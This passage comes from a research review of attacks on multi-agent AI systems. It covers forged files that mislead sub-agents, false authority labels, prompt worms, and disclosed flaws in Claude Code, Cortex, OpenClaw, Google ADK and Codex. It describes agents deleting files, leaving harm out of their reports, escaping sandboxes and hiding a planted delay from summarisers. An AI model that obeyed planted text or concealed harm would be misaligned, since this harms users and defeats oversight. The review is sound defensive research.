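- a notice correcting the earlier record;
- a note by a senior archivist, who claims that people have misread the record;
- several later sources that repeat the false version;
- a combination of all three, with five forged documents in a store of 35 files;
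- a control version of the correction notice without the two flaws;
- an explicit instruction to the agent, as in ordinary prompt injection.

A run counted as a failure only if the model answered correctly without the forgery and then gave the attacker's answer with it.

Opus 5 directed Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol directed GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex. Wang and Mannby report that they forced the orchestrators to delegate. In Claude Code, they used a setting that removed Opus's own file tools. Codex had no equivalent, so they told Sol to delegate and checked each run. They also wrote a harness of about 200 lines that let them control everything and pair more models.

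### Results for strong and weak readers

The table shows how often the attacker's answer won in each arrangement.

| Harness and forgery | Orchestrator alone | Weaker model alone | Orchestrator with weaker sub-agent | Orchestrator with equal sub-agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1/180 | 22/180 | 20/180 | 0/180 |
| Claude Code, combination | 1/180 | 136/180 | 75/180 | 0/180 |
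| Codex, archivist's note | 0/180 | 58/180 | 44/180 | 1/180 |
| Researchers' harness, repeated sources | 0/540 | – | 553/900 | 11/540 |

The last two columns are good evidence that the weaker model matters more than delegation itself. Delegating to a weaker sub-agent also caused no errors in either product when the store contained no forgery.

Wang and Mannby's claim that an equally capable sub-agent leaves the error rate unchanged is slightly too strong. In their own harness, errors rose from 0 to 11 in 540 runs, so delegation itself seems to cause a few errors. The wording of the task may also contribute. An orchestrator tends to ask its sub-agent what is in the files, whereas the researchers asked the orchestrator to choose between two names. They could match the wording only in their own harness, and they don't report the result.

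The paper's title, *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, fits the results for the archivist's note fairly well. It fits those for the combined forgeries less well, because the team was much safer than its weakest member, Haiku, failing in 75 runs compared with 136 for Haiku alone. The team was still far less safe than its strongest member.

The team also didn't simply repeat Haiku's mistakes. Of the 136 facts Haiku got wrong by itself, the team got 57 wrong, almost exactly the number expected if the two sets of errors were unrelated. The team got another 18 wrong that Haiku had answered correctly. Repeated measurements of the same fact disagreed 13% of the time across the study, so the counts in the table are approximate.

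### How common the pairing is

Sub-agents in both products normally run on the parent's model, although Wang and Mannby describe the weaker models as the sub-agents that both spawn by default. Claude Code's Explore agent was once an exception. In October 2025, Willison quoted an Anthropic product manager as saying that Haiku 4.5 powered it, but Anthropic's release notes (2026) show that it switched to the main session's model around the start of July 2026.

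The pairing is still realistic, because Terra is the cheaper model that OpenAI suggests for scanning files. Claude Code also has a built-in sub-agent for reading web pages, which runs on a Haiku model by default. If a developer runs a reviewer on Haiku, any sub-agents it spawns also use Haiku by default, according to Claude Code's *Sub-agents* page.

The forged-file test used an older version of Haiku. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of automated injection attacks, lists Haiku 5.5 as a current model, but nobody appears to have repeated the test with it.

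### What makes a reader weak

The figure of 553 failures in 900 runs combines five pairings, some with very old models. The results for each pairing in the researchers' harness were:

| Orchestrator | Sub-agent | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-20b | 148/180 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-3.5-turbo | 118/180 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | 98/180 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | 97/180 |
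| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5-nano | 92/180 |

With GPT-4o-mini as the reader, it made almost no difference whether Opus or Sonnet gave the instructions. The table doesn't really support Wang and Mannby's claim that harm rises steadily as the sub-agent gets weaker, because the open-weight gpt-oss-20b did worst even though it is newer and generally more capable than GPT-3.5-turbo.

In the simulations, the models worked from text in a prompt and had no folder to search. Opus 5 accepted a forged document in 91% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in all of them, and Haiku 4.5 in only 26%. When another agent merely asserted the wrong answer, Opus 5 and Sol never accepted it, while Haiku did 28% of the time. Across 18 models, those that resisted forged documents tended to be vulnerable to bare assertions, and vice versa.

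Other experiments give little reason to treat a model's general capability as a measure of its safety. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections, GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of attack runs and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a large public competition in which a model's family and training mattered more than its raw capability. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) measured how far planted social media comments shifted the judgement of agents in a chain. The effect varied fourfold depending on which model read the comments, but the arrangement of the chain made no difference.

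A developer choosing a cheap model to read files would therefore need to test it on forged records, because its general benchmark scores or its results against ordinary injections could easily be misleading.

### What the sub-agent's report leaves out

Claude Code passes on the sub-agent's messages, so the researchers could compare what Haiku reported with what Opus noticed. With the combined forgeries, Opus pointed out the missing catalogue information in all 180 runs when it opened the forged file itself, but Haiku's report mentioned it in only 96.

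| Haiku's report | Runs | Opus gave the attacker's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mentioned the warning sign | 96 | 21 (22%) |
| Left it out | 84 | 54 (64%) |

Haiku's omission of the warning sign from its reports probably explains a good part of the harm, but not all of it. Opus accepted the false claim in 22% of the runs in which Haiku reported the problem, compared with less than 1% when Opus read the same record directly. If every report had included the warning and Opus had still failed 22% of the time, there would have been about 39 failures instead of 75. That calculation assumes the warning caused the difference, but warnings were not randomly assigned to reports, and Haiku may have mentioned the problem mostly in runs where it had also read the other files more carefully.

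The results for the archivist's note are a reason to doubt the simple explanation. Haiku left out the warning sign far more often in this case, in 125 of 180 reports, but Opus went wrong in only 16 of those 125 runs (13%). When the report included the warning, Opus went wrong in 4 of 55 runs (7%). These rates are too close to distinguish in this experiment.

Models can also be more likely to accept a report when it comes from a sub-agent than when the same text comes from a fellow agent. Wang and Mannby presented one forged report both ways, with identical wording, and models accepted it in 102 of 120 runs as a sub-agent's result and in 18 of 39 as a fellow agent's message. This may partly explain why Opus accepted Haiku's conclusion even when the report contained reasons to doubt it.

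### Whether delegation discourages checking

Opus used its tools less when it delegated. With the combined forgeries, it averaged 6.3 turns with tools when it searched the store itself and 3.2 when Haiku searched. Wang and Mannby suggest that delegation removes the occasion to check a claim, even though the orchestrator still can.

Wang and Mannby call this a hypothesis, and their design supports it only weakly. In Claude Code, the setting that forced Opus to delegate also removed its file tools, so it could check the original only by sending another sub-agent. This made a drop in turns almost certain. They haven't run the test needed to check the hypothesis, which would keep delegation the same and either require or forbid one look at the original record.

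Failures without an attacker fit the hypothesis somewhat better. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced where errors entered failed runs, including some by Magentic-One, the orchestrator from the hijacking experiments. In 90% of Magentic-One's failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error, but the system never used it.

The attack did not work in a code repository, where one search can settle a question about the code. Wang and Mannby cite this as support for their hypothesis but give no counts. The result is encouraging for developers reviewing an unfamiliar repository, at least for claims about what the code contains. Software projects also have records that a search of the code can't confirm. When the researchers repeated the test with an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive, orchestrators working alone made no errors in 59 runs. With weaker sub-agents,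 they failed in 8 to 14 of the 20 runs for each set of records.

### Forgeries that fooled the orchestrator too

Wang and Mannby report that strong orchestrators made only two errors in 1,080 runs when they read the files themselves. But this total covers just four of the eleven combinations of harness and forgery that the two researchers tested. Across all eleven, the orchestrators made 686 errors in 2,340 runs, or 29%. Many of these errors came from the control forgeries, which had no flaws and which Opus and Sol accepted almost every time. A careful person might well have accepted those too, since nothing distinguished them from real corrections. Without the controls, the error rate is still about 17%.

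Sol alone accepted the ordinary correction notice in 172 of 180 runs, so adding Terra could only raise the number of failures slightly, to all 180. Opus detected the same forgery more often, failing in 31 runs alone and 128 with Haiku. Delegation adds the most risk when the strong model can detect a forgery and the weak one can't, and the forgeries that meet this condition vary by product. Repeated false sources caused the 553 failures in the researchers' own harness but none in Codex, with or without Terra.

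Explicit instructions failed everywhere the researchers tried them, though again they give no counts. Ordinary injections did little better in the hijacking experiments.

### Errors passed along a chain

In a separate simulation, an attacker argued with a worker agent until the worker accepted a wrong answer. The worker then wrote a report for an aggregator, an agent that combines other agents' results. The aggregator saw neither the argument nor the original passage. The researchers tried five models as the aggregator, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

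With an honest worker, the aggregators made no errors in 780 runs. When the attacker had fooled the worker, they repeated its error in 751 of 757 runs. Each aggregator had two possible answers and a single report supporting one of them, so it had no evidence on which to disagree. The result shows that a strong model at the end of a chain can't correct an error by judgement alone.

When the researchers also gave the aggregators the original passage, errors fell to 0 in 780, even though the attacker still fooled the workers as often as before. Wang and Mannby conclude that the aggregators had made errors because they lacked access to the evidence. This explanation is convincing for these short passages with one clear answer, but a model doesn't always use the evidence it has. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) describes agents that cited the correct evidence in their reasoning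 but then adopted another agent's wrong conclusion.

### Checking against the original

Wang and Mannby also tried adding a check to a real harness, in a small test with 40 runs per version.

| Version | Failures |
| --- | --- |
| No check | 15/40 |
| The sub-agent has to quote the original record | 3/40 |
| A verifier knows only that the store may be unreliable | 1/40 |
| The orchestrator has to read the record itself | 0/40 |

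All three measures helped, but the samples are too small to rank them. The true failure rate could be from about 3% to 20% with quotation and from under 1% to 13% with the general warning. A warning is easy to add, but an agent that distrusts its files might also reject genuine corrections. The researchers don't report how often that happened.

A final review without the original documents is probably much less useful. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied errors passing through a series of agents and found that a check at the end reduced the share of errors that survived from 60.7% to only 58.4%. By then, earlier agents had rewritten the claims and discarded the information needed to test them.

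Keeping the originals also uses up context, which delegation is meant to save. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) planted an error in a chain of memory updates with a fixed space limit. Models that gave priority to keeping the source recovered from the error nearly every time while the source fitted within the limit. The source still fitted in only about 70% of chains after four steps and in none after eight, and the recovery rate fell accordingly.

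The original may also be the text the attacker wrote. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, hiding the planted comments from later agents reduced the comments' effect by 54% over two handoffs, and more of the effect remained when every agent could see them. Wang and Mannby's aggregators did so well with the source because it was the genuine passage. An orchestrator that opens a folder containing both versions still has to decide which to trust, and Sol usually got that wrong with the correction notice.

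## Experiments with a sub-agent that is already compromised

A forged file can make an honest sub-agent report something false, and later agents tend to repeat it, as the aggregators in Wang and Mannby's simulation did in 751 of 757 runs. Other experiments start with a sub-agent that already works against the user and measure what the other agents do. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) includes both agents that are hostile when they join and agents that an attacker takes over later, for instance by prompt injection. Either kind may also get an honest agent to do the harmful part, which makes the culprit harder to trace.

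A compromised sub-agent doesn't need to understand the whole system to cause harm if the orchestrator hands it the right task and permissions. Naik and colleagues had expected its reach to be limited because only the orchestrator has that understanding.

### False labels and the authority they bring

In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (September 2026), Mao, Qian and colleagues tested how orchestrators give authority to sub-agents. In each of 1,890 tasks, an orchestrator directs four sub-agents. One has a private goal, which is to ignore a risk (making it careless rather than hostile), carry out an attack or gain authority. The other three work for the user. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so it has to choose a sub-agent to make each change.

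The orchestrator sees a label for each sub-agent. Depending on the task, the label gives the sub-agent's model, its tier (frontier or efficient) or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's model family. The researchers showed true labels, swapped them or hid them. The label never affected which model was running.

The experiments used eight orchestrators: a frontier model and a cheaper one from each of OpenAI, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax. All eight ran in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness. Four also ran in OpenClaw and four in Pi, two other harnesses. An AI judge scored the 27,826 valid runs from these 16 combinations. The table shows how false labels changed how the orchestrators treated the risky sub-agent in OpenCode.

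| What the risky sub-agent got | Label changed | True label | False label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first call | Tier | 12.3% | 33.9% |
| A share of the work | Model | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| A share of the work | Family | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| A role, in tasks with contradicting evidence | Model | 68.4% | 82.0% |
| Permissions | Tier | 13.9% | 19.2% |
| Control over an action | Family | 18.1% | 25.3% |

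The paper gives more prominence to a larger effect, in which the orchestrator obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and 74.6% with reversed labels. The 25.9% is hard to reconcile with the 62.3% of tasks in which the same sub-agent received work under true labels, so the figures in the table are safer to rely on.

Some of the difference may also come from the models behind the labels rather than the labels themselves. Each scenario has 63 tasks, enough to cover every combination of the seven label settings, three private goals and three rules on how many sub-agents to consult. That is too few to also test each combination with all four possible team line-ups. In the paper's side-by-side examples, the label and the line-up change together.

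### When another sub-agent objects

Mao, Qian and colleagues also looked at runs in which another sub-agent contradicted the risky one. The orchestrator still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of these runs on average. The rate ranged from 48.0% for MiniMax-M3 in OpenClaw to 100% for Kimi-K2.6 in OpenCode, and was 48.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode.

The 72.0% average is not the share of all runs that went wrong. The paper's count of failure types lists authority persisting after contradiction in only 760 of the 27,826 valid runs (2.7%). If both figures describe the same event, the average is based on roughly a thousand runs.

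When the orchestrator could choose how many sub-agents to consult, 73.2% of tasks contained no evidence against any response. Making it consult all four sub-agents reduced this to 48.8%. When all four responded, the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks if a correction came before the first action, compared with 56.5% if it came later. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

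The harness affected how often the orchestrator could see a safer response, which was visible in 65.6% of OpenCode tasks but only 20.0% of OpenClaw tasks. The same orchestrator could therefore receive this warning in one harness but not in the other.

In a test with MiniMax-M3, checking that labels were genuine raised the score for final harm in all three harnesses, by 0.2 to 6.5 points out of 100. A genuine label shows which model is running but doesn't show whether somebody has tampered with its instructions. Hiding the labels improved results in 20 of the 24 combinations of harness and measure, though final harm rose slightly in OpenCode and Pi.

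### Harm missing from the final answer

In one run, a user asked MiniMax-M3, running in Pi, for programming advice from a local page. The page also contained an instruction to delete a file. The first sub-agent deleted it, and so did the second, whose job was to verify the first one's work. Only one sub-agent in the team had the attacker's goal, so at least one of the two followed the page's instruction without having that goal. The final answer gave the advice but didn't mention the missing file.

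A team of GLM-4.7 agents in OpenCode had to write market notes from another page. The risky sub-agent changed a phone number in an unrelated contact file. Another sub-agent recognised that the instruction to change the number had been planted, but the orchestrator never had anyone check the contact file. The orchestrator correctly reported that the notes were complete, but the altered number remained in the contact file.

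GPT-5.6 Sol came closer to catching a similar change. A sub-agent in Pi altered a phone number before listing the user's contacts, and a second sub-agent noticed that the number looked odd. The orchestrator noted the anomaly but still gave the user the altered number. On the same task in OpenCode, the sub-agent only read the contacts, and the list was correct.

Mao, Qian and colleagues don't report how often final answers didn't mention harm, so these cases show only that it can happen. But the cases make the repository review look less reassuring, because the developer normally sees a summary, and a useful summary isn't evidence that the sub-agents did nothing else.

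### Requests from another agent

A compromised agent can also pass the harmful work to an uncompromised one. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models available by July 2025 would install malware when the request reached them in three different ways. In one test, a user typed the request. In another, it was hidden in a document that the agent read. In the third, the agent that read the document asked a second agent with terminal access to run the command.

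| Route | Models that ran the malware at least once |
| --- | --- |
| Request typed by a user | 17 of 18 |
| Text hidden in a document | 15 of 18 |
| Request from another agent | 18 of 18 |

The claim that models refuse people but obey fellow agents rests on very few models. Only Llama 4 refused every typed request and then complied with the other agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted the document, but both complied with a user. The counts also treat a model as vulnerable if even one of up to 18 attempts succeeded. A more informative comparison uses the best single wording for each route. On that measure, the other agent's request worked on all 18 models and the document worked on 14.

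Lupinacci and colleagues attribute the gap to trust between agents, but their experiment can't isolate trust. The second agent received only the command, without the pressuring text around it, and its whole job was to carry out instructions. Wang and Mannby ran a cleaner test with their forged report, sending the same words to the same agent and changing only the sender. Models in that test trusted a sub-agent more than a fellow agent.

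The agent's tools made a large difference. Lupinacci and colleagues gave three of the models a tool that could only run a basic network check. Typed requests and poisoned documents still got malicious commands through it, but requests from another agent failed because the second agent extracted the network address and dropped the rest, including the malicious command. When the second agent had a more flexible tool, all three models ran the malware again.

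### Where refusals get lost

When one agent objects, the rest of the team has to act on the objection. Arora, Joel and colleagues at Microsoft Research studied this in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*. The attack came in the user's prompt and none of the agents was compromised at the start, so the experiment shows how a team handles a harmful task that has already entered the system.

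The experiments compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs, mainly using GPT-4o. In the centralised designs, an orchestrator assigns the work, and in the decentralised ones, agents hand it to each other. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that each design completed.

| Design | Harmful code | Injected prompts | Harmful web tasks | Harmful tool use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
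| Single agent | 62.5% | 81.5% | 46.0% | 57.3% |
| Magentic-One, centralised | 83.7% | 92.5% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| LangGraph, centralised | 52.8% | 75.6% | 16.8% | 19.0% |
| OpenAI Agents, centralised | 69.8% | 70.7% | – | – |
| Swarm, decentralised | 73.0% | 99.0% | 15.9% | 65.9% |
| LangGraph, decentralised | 24.5% | 84.0% | 17.6% | 27.6% |

(The published outcomes for OpenAI Agents on harmful tool use add up to more than 100%, so the table omits them.)

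Magentic-One did worse than the single agent on two of the four sets of tasks and better on the other two. LangGraph's two designs differed by 28 percentage points on harmful code. A developer can therefore infer little from a label such as "centralised" about how a particular team will behave.

The logs show where the safeguards failed. Magentic-One's orchestrator gives its web agent one small step at a time, such as opening a page, so the web agent can't identify the overall task. In 66% of harmful web tasks, no agent in the team objected. The figure was 30% for LangGraph, whose orchestrator passes on larger subtasks.

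Magentic-One also had no clear rule for what to do when its planner refused. It could still call the sub-agents and rely on them to refuse, which they often did. In the harmful-code runs, an agent objected about 21% of the time, and the system went ahead anyway in about two-fifths of those cases. Arora and colleagues call ignored sub-agent refusals infrequent, which is true across all runs, but they occurred in about a third of the runs in which a sub-agent objected.

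### How the arrangement changes the result

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) kept the harmful tasks fixed and varied how the agents were arranged. It tested 13 arrangements in a web browser, in a coding environment and on a simulated desktop. Here too the attacker was the user, and the paper leaves hostile agents inside the system for later work.

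In the browser, GPT-4o completed 10% of the harmful tasks by itself and 5% when an orchestrator passed its plan to a single agent. With two specialists, each holding only some of the tools, the rate was 38%. The orchestrator refused less often while planning, and the specialists saw only pieces of the task that looked harmless. This setup also did slightly better on ordinary tasks, so a developer testing only for performance would have chosen the more dangerous version.

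The next comparison used four specialist agents. In a star, all messages go through the orchestrator. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next, and in a mesh, the agents message each other directly. The figures are the percentage of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed.

| Environment | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Browser | 10.0% | 31.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
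| Code | 9.4% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 20.6% |
| Desktop | 4.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 13.6% |

The star team did worst in the browser and best of the three teams elsewhere. Hagag and colleagues suggest that the coding chain failed because it followed the normal engineering sequence of design, coding and review, so a harmful request looked like an approved specification by the time it reached the later agents. Giving all agents a shared memory made no consistent difference. The desktop results are the least certain because they rest on only 44 harmful tasks.

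Newer models were much less affected. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of harmful browser tasks in any arrangement and none of the coding ones. Splitting the work still made weaker models complete more harmful tasks, with Qwen3-VL rising from 9% to 40% in the browser. Splitting also made GPT-5.4 far more vulnerable to Malla and Siby's fake login page, where the attack came from the web instead of the user, so its low rates here don't show that GPT-5.4 teams are safe.

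### Early work on attacks that copy themselves

Researchers had earlier simulated how far a compromise could spread if each affected agent passed it on. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built a self-replicating prompt for email assistants, known as Morris II after a 1988 computer worm. An assistant retrieves a poisoned email while drafting a message, copies the hostile instructions into the draft and sends them to the next assistant. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the three researchers tested the prompt on 2,000 emails from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. The attack works only if the software automatically stores and retrieves incoming mail, and nobody has observed it spreading through public email.

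*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng et al., 2024) simulated up to a million agents running LLaVA-1.5, an early model that accepts images. The agents chatted in random pairs and shared pictures. After the researchers put one manipulated image in one agent's memory, nearly all the agents were producing harmful output within 27 to 31 rounds.

The mathematics resembles a model of an epidemic. Let *c* be the share of agents carrying the image, β the chance that a carrier passes it to a partner, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. Only the agent asking the questions can infect the other, so each pair produces a new carrier with probability βc(1 − c). There is one pair for every two agents, which gives

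dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

If β is greater than 2γ, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β. For example, it settles at 60% when β = 0.5 and γ = 0.1. If β is 2γ or less, the infection dies out. A defence can therefore succeed without stopping every transmission, provided agents lose the image fast enough. When β exceeds 2γ, the starting share of carriers affects how long the spread takes but not the final share. Going from a million agents to a billion adds only about 14 rounds if every exposure succeeds and no agent recovers.

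*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested text attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, instead of image attacks on LLaVA. The first agent in a chain read a poisoned document and passed on a copy of the hostile instructions with its work. According to Triedman and colleagues' summary, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with GPT-4o. When agents could see only part of the earlier messages, copying the instructions from agent to agent was the only method that reliably got past the second agent.

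Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents. In the 50-agent town, hostile instructions spread from one infected agent to all the others in about 11 turns, but only when the hostile text also manipulated the score that determined which memories an agent recalled. Without that manipulation, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero, so the spread depended as much on the memory system as on the model.

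These results are now mainly of historical interest, because companies have replaced the models and a town of randomly chatting agents is unlike a coding team. Later work gives mixed evidence on whether the threat has faded. *AgentWorm* (2026), which describes the OpenClaw attack that copied itself through startup files, covers five models, so this kind of attack did not end with GPT-4o. In the public configurations it surveyed, nobody had turned on the controls that could stop the copying. Much of the remaining risk may therefore come from how people configure agents, which a better model won't necessarily fix.

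### From a compromise to an overall risk

Experiments that plant a compromised agent can show how much damage follows and which arrangements contain it, but not how often an attacker gets that far. Mao, Qian and colleagues wrote the risky sub-agents' goals into their instructions, and Gu and colleagues put the image into the first agent's memory by hand. Cai and colleagues likewise assume a compromised parent when they study how sub-agents inherit contamination.

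An experiment that starts with a compromised sub-agent doesn't measure how often sub-agents become compromised, so its result can be much higher than the overall chance of harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hostile text corrupts a sub-agent in 2% of repository reviews, and that a corrupted sub-agent gets the orchestrator to act on its advice 70% of the time. The experiment would give a figure of 70%, but the chance of harm in one review is 0.02 × 0.70 = 1.4%. Across 50 separate reviews with the same odds, the chance of at least one harmful outcome is about 51%.

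The multiplication assumes that the two steps are independent, so a sub-agent corrupted by real hostile text would influence the orchestrator as often as one that researchers corrupted on purpose. The true risk could be above 1.4% because text that fools the sub-agent may be unusually good at fooling the orchestrator too, particularly if both run on the same model. It could also be lower, since an agent that picked up a hostile instruction partway through a task may follow it less faithfully than one whose standing instructions contain it.

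## Vulnerabilities and incidents reported in deployed systems

Reports from deployed products offer some evidence of whether attacks work outside experiments, but that evidence varies in strength. Some reports describe a flaw that the vendor has since fixed. In others, researchers attacked their own machines to show that an attack works. Only a few describe attacks on people who had not agreed to take part.

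Many of the flaws have a severity score out of 10 and a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue of security flaws. The score reflects how much harm a flaw could do and how hard it is to exploit, not how often anyone has exploited it.

### Claude Code's project settings

Three flaws in Claude Code let attackers use a repository's configuration files to target developers who opened the repository in the tool. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) disclosed the flaws in *Caught in the Hook*, published for the security company Check Point in February 2026, after Anthropic had fixed all three. The severity scores below come from ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution*.

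| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The repository's startup scripts (hooks) ran without separate approval | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 8.7 |
| The repository could approve its own tool servers (CVE-2025-59536) | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 8.7 |
| The repository could redirect the developer's API key to an attacker (CVE-2026-21852) | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 5.3 |

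With the first flaw, the developer had agreed to open the folder, but the prompt gave no warning that scripts would run immediately. The other two flaws took effect before the developer could answer the prompt. The first two flaws let an attacker run any command on the developer's machine. The third has the lowest score but could affect more people, because Donenfeld and Vanunu found that one stolen key gave access to files shared by a whole team.

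In all of these attacks, the harness acted on the settings by itself, so even a model that ignored every planted instruction would not have stopped them.

Anthropic's fixes stopped tool servers from starting, and network requests from being sent, before the user agrees. For hooks, it wrote a clearer warning, so a repository's hooks could still run once the user trusted the folder. Gabay confirmed this in June in *The Repo Ran First* (2026). That trust also carries over to later versions, so an update can add a malicious hook to a previously harmless repository. Google told Gabay that the same behaviour in Gemini CLI was intended, and Anthropic had not replied when Gabay published. Codex asked the user to review each new hook separately and showed the command the hook would run.

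As of 5 November 2026, *Caught in the Hook*, the disclosure's page on OffSeq's vulnerability tracker, listed CVE-2025-59536 as not known to be exploited. This is mildly reassuring, but a developer might never have noticed one extra command running at startup.

### Snowflake's late warning

Snowflake, which hosts business data, had a similar problem with its coding agent, Cortex Code, although here the attacker did have to influence the model. Planted text could lead the agent to run commands outside its sandbox without the user's approval. Researchers found the flaw two days after the product's release, according to PromptArmor's *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware*.

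The injected text could be in a repository's README. The agent's machine held the user's Snowflake login, so the possible consequences included data theft and deletion of database tables, according to daily.dev's summary of the disclosure. A sub-agent also lost part of the context, so the main agent warned the user about the malicious command only after it had run.

Snowflake learned of the flaw on 5 February 2026 and released a fix on 28 February. The fix installs automatically when the user restarts the program. GCVE's April catalogue entry, *CVE-2026-6442* (2026), describes exploitation as dependent on the model and not guaranteed to work, and records no known attacks.

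In Wang and Mannby's forged-file experiments, the warning signs often never reached the main agent at all.

### OpenClaw's rules for new sub-agents

The reports most relevant to spawning concern OpenClaw, the personal agent that Cai and colleagues used to demonstrate inherited contamination. In early 2026, a sandboxed agent could create a child that ran without a sandbox under a different agent's settings, which gave the child access that its parent lacked. GCVE's *GHSA-p7gr-f84w-hqg5* (2026) reproduces the advisory of 2 March, which limits the problem to installations where agents may spawn children under one another's settings. OpenClaw now prevents sandboxed agents from creating unsandboxed children.

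OSV's *CVE-2026-32048* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 7.7. The attacker must already have a sandboxed session. Hostile text in a repository might provide one, but nobody appears to have demonstrated the complete attack.

OpenClaw fixed two less severe flaws that also arose at spawning, each with a severity score of 2.3. OSV's *CVE-2026-44997* (2026) reports that restricted sub-agents could start child sessions that did not inherit limits on how many children they could create, how deep the tree could grow or which agents they could call. OSV's *CVE-2026-53826* (2026) reports that a sandboxed parent's child could learn where the real workspace was on the host machine.

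In both the sandbox escape and the missing limits, a child agent failed to inherit a restriction that it should have had. Cai and colleagues worried most about the opposite failure, and their model traces hostile text that a child should not have inherited. The registry they propose would still rule out the sandbox escape, because a parent could never grant access beyond its own.

### Google's public and privileged agents

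Google's Agent Development Kit, the framework that Trail of Bits used for its hijacking demonstrations, has a public repository where anyone can propose a change or report a problem. In mid-2026, Google used AI agents to sort these submissions. Other agents with more authority were supposed to respond only to trusted members of the project.

*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how the first kind of agent could set off the second. The sorting agent posted comments from an account with trusted-member status. If a stranger's submission caused it to post a request to the privileged agent, the request passed the membership check. This is another confused deputy, because the software correctly identified the account that posted the comment but did not detect that the request came from a stranger.

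Lisichkin of Pillar Security sent Google two reports in June. The first described an attack that let an outsider edit other people's comments and make a malicious change look reviewed and approved, though a person still had to accept the change. The second involved two agents that Google had added days later, one to analyse reported problems and one to write fixes. An outsider could have run commands on the machine running the fix-writing agent and stolen the credentials stored there.

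Google had removed the second pair's automated jobs by 2 July and confirmed the fix on 21 July. In response to the first report, it strengthened the repository's protections but declined to pay a reward because the attack still depended on fooling a maintainer. In response to the second report, it noted that new code went through another internal review before reaching the codebase.

Pillar calls this the first practical case of one agent being used to attack another in production. The vulnerable configuration was live, but Lisichkin tested the handover in a copy with separate accounts. Another researcher had already made Google's live sorting agent output planted text, which is evidence that the first step of the attack works. Lisichkin also gave Google a log of other people's injection attempts. No one has reported that an outsider completed the attack on the real repository.

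The OECD lists the case in its public monitor of AI incidents and hazards as *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026). A count of entries in such a monitor would therefore include attacks demonstrated by researchers as well as harm to users.

### Demonstrations on Claude Code and Codex

In June 2026, researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, built a repository that looked like an ordinary software project and asked Claude Code to get it running (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026, *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*). While following the setup instructions, the agent ran a script that fetched its malicious payload from outside the repository. The attacker then controlled the machine with the developer's permissions and could read any stored passwords or keys.

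Hall and Engelbrecht argue correctly that no human reviewer would have seen the malicious command, but the setup script that fetched and ran it was in the repository. A careful reviewer could have objected to a script that runs whatever an outside source supplies. Hall and Engelbrecht do not name the model, give a success rate or report a reply from Anthropic, so the demonstration shows only that the attack worked at least once.

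NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test of Codex by the company's red team. The test assumed that the attacker could already run code, through a malicious library that the project relied on. When the library ran, it wrote a new AGENTS.md file. Codex was supposed to change a greeting, but it followed the file instead and added a five-minute delay to the program.

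The agent also left a comment in the code asking AI summarisers not to mention the delay, and a second agent, which wrote the summary for human reviewers, complied. This is a small example of one agent passing hostile instructions to another, and it worked with internet access switched off.

NVIDIA reported the problem on 1 July 2025. On 19 August, OpenAI decided not to change anything, reasoning that anyone who controls a library can already do comparable damage. NVIDIA accepts this reasoning. However, a malicious library normally has to contain the harmful code itself, while this one caused a trusted tool to write the code and describe it as something else.

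*Exploit Brief*, from the policy research group AI Now Institute, is the closest published match to the repository review in this report. Published no earlier than June 2026, it describes an attack on agents that were checking whether a third-party library was secure. The attack worked on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5, all in modes that approve actions automatically. The attacker needed only text spread through the library's source code, with no hooks, skills or configuration files, so removing the repository's agent settings before the review would not have prevented the attack. These models now have successors, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on them.

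### The Miasma worm

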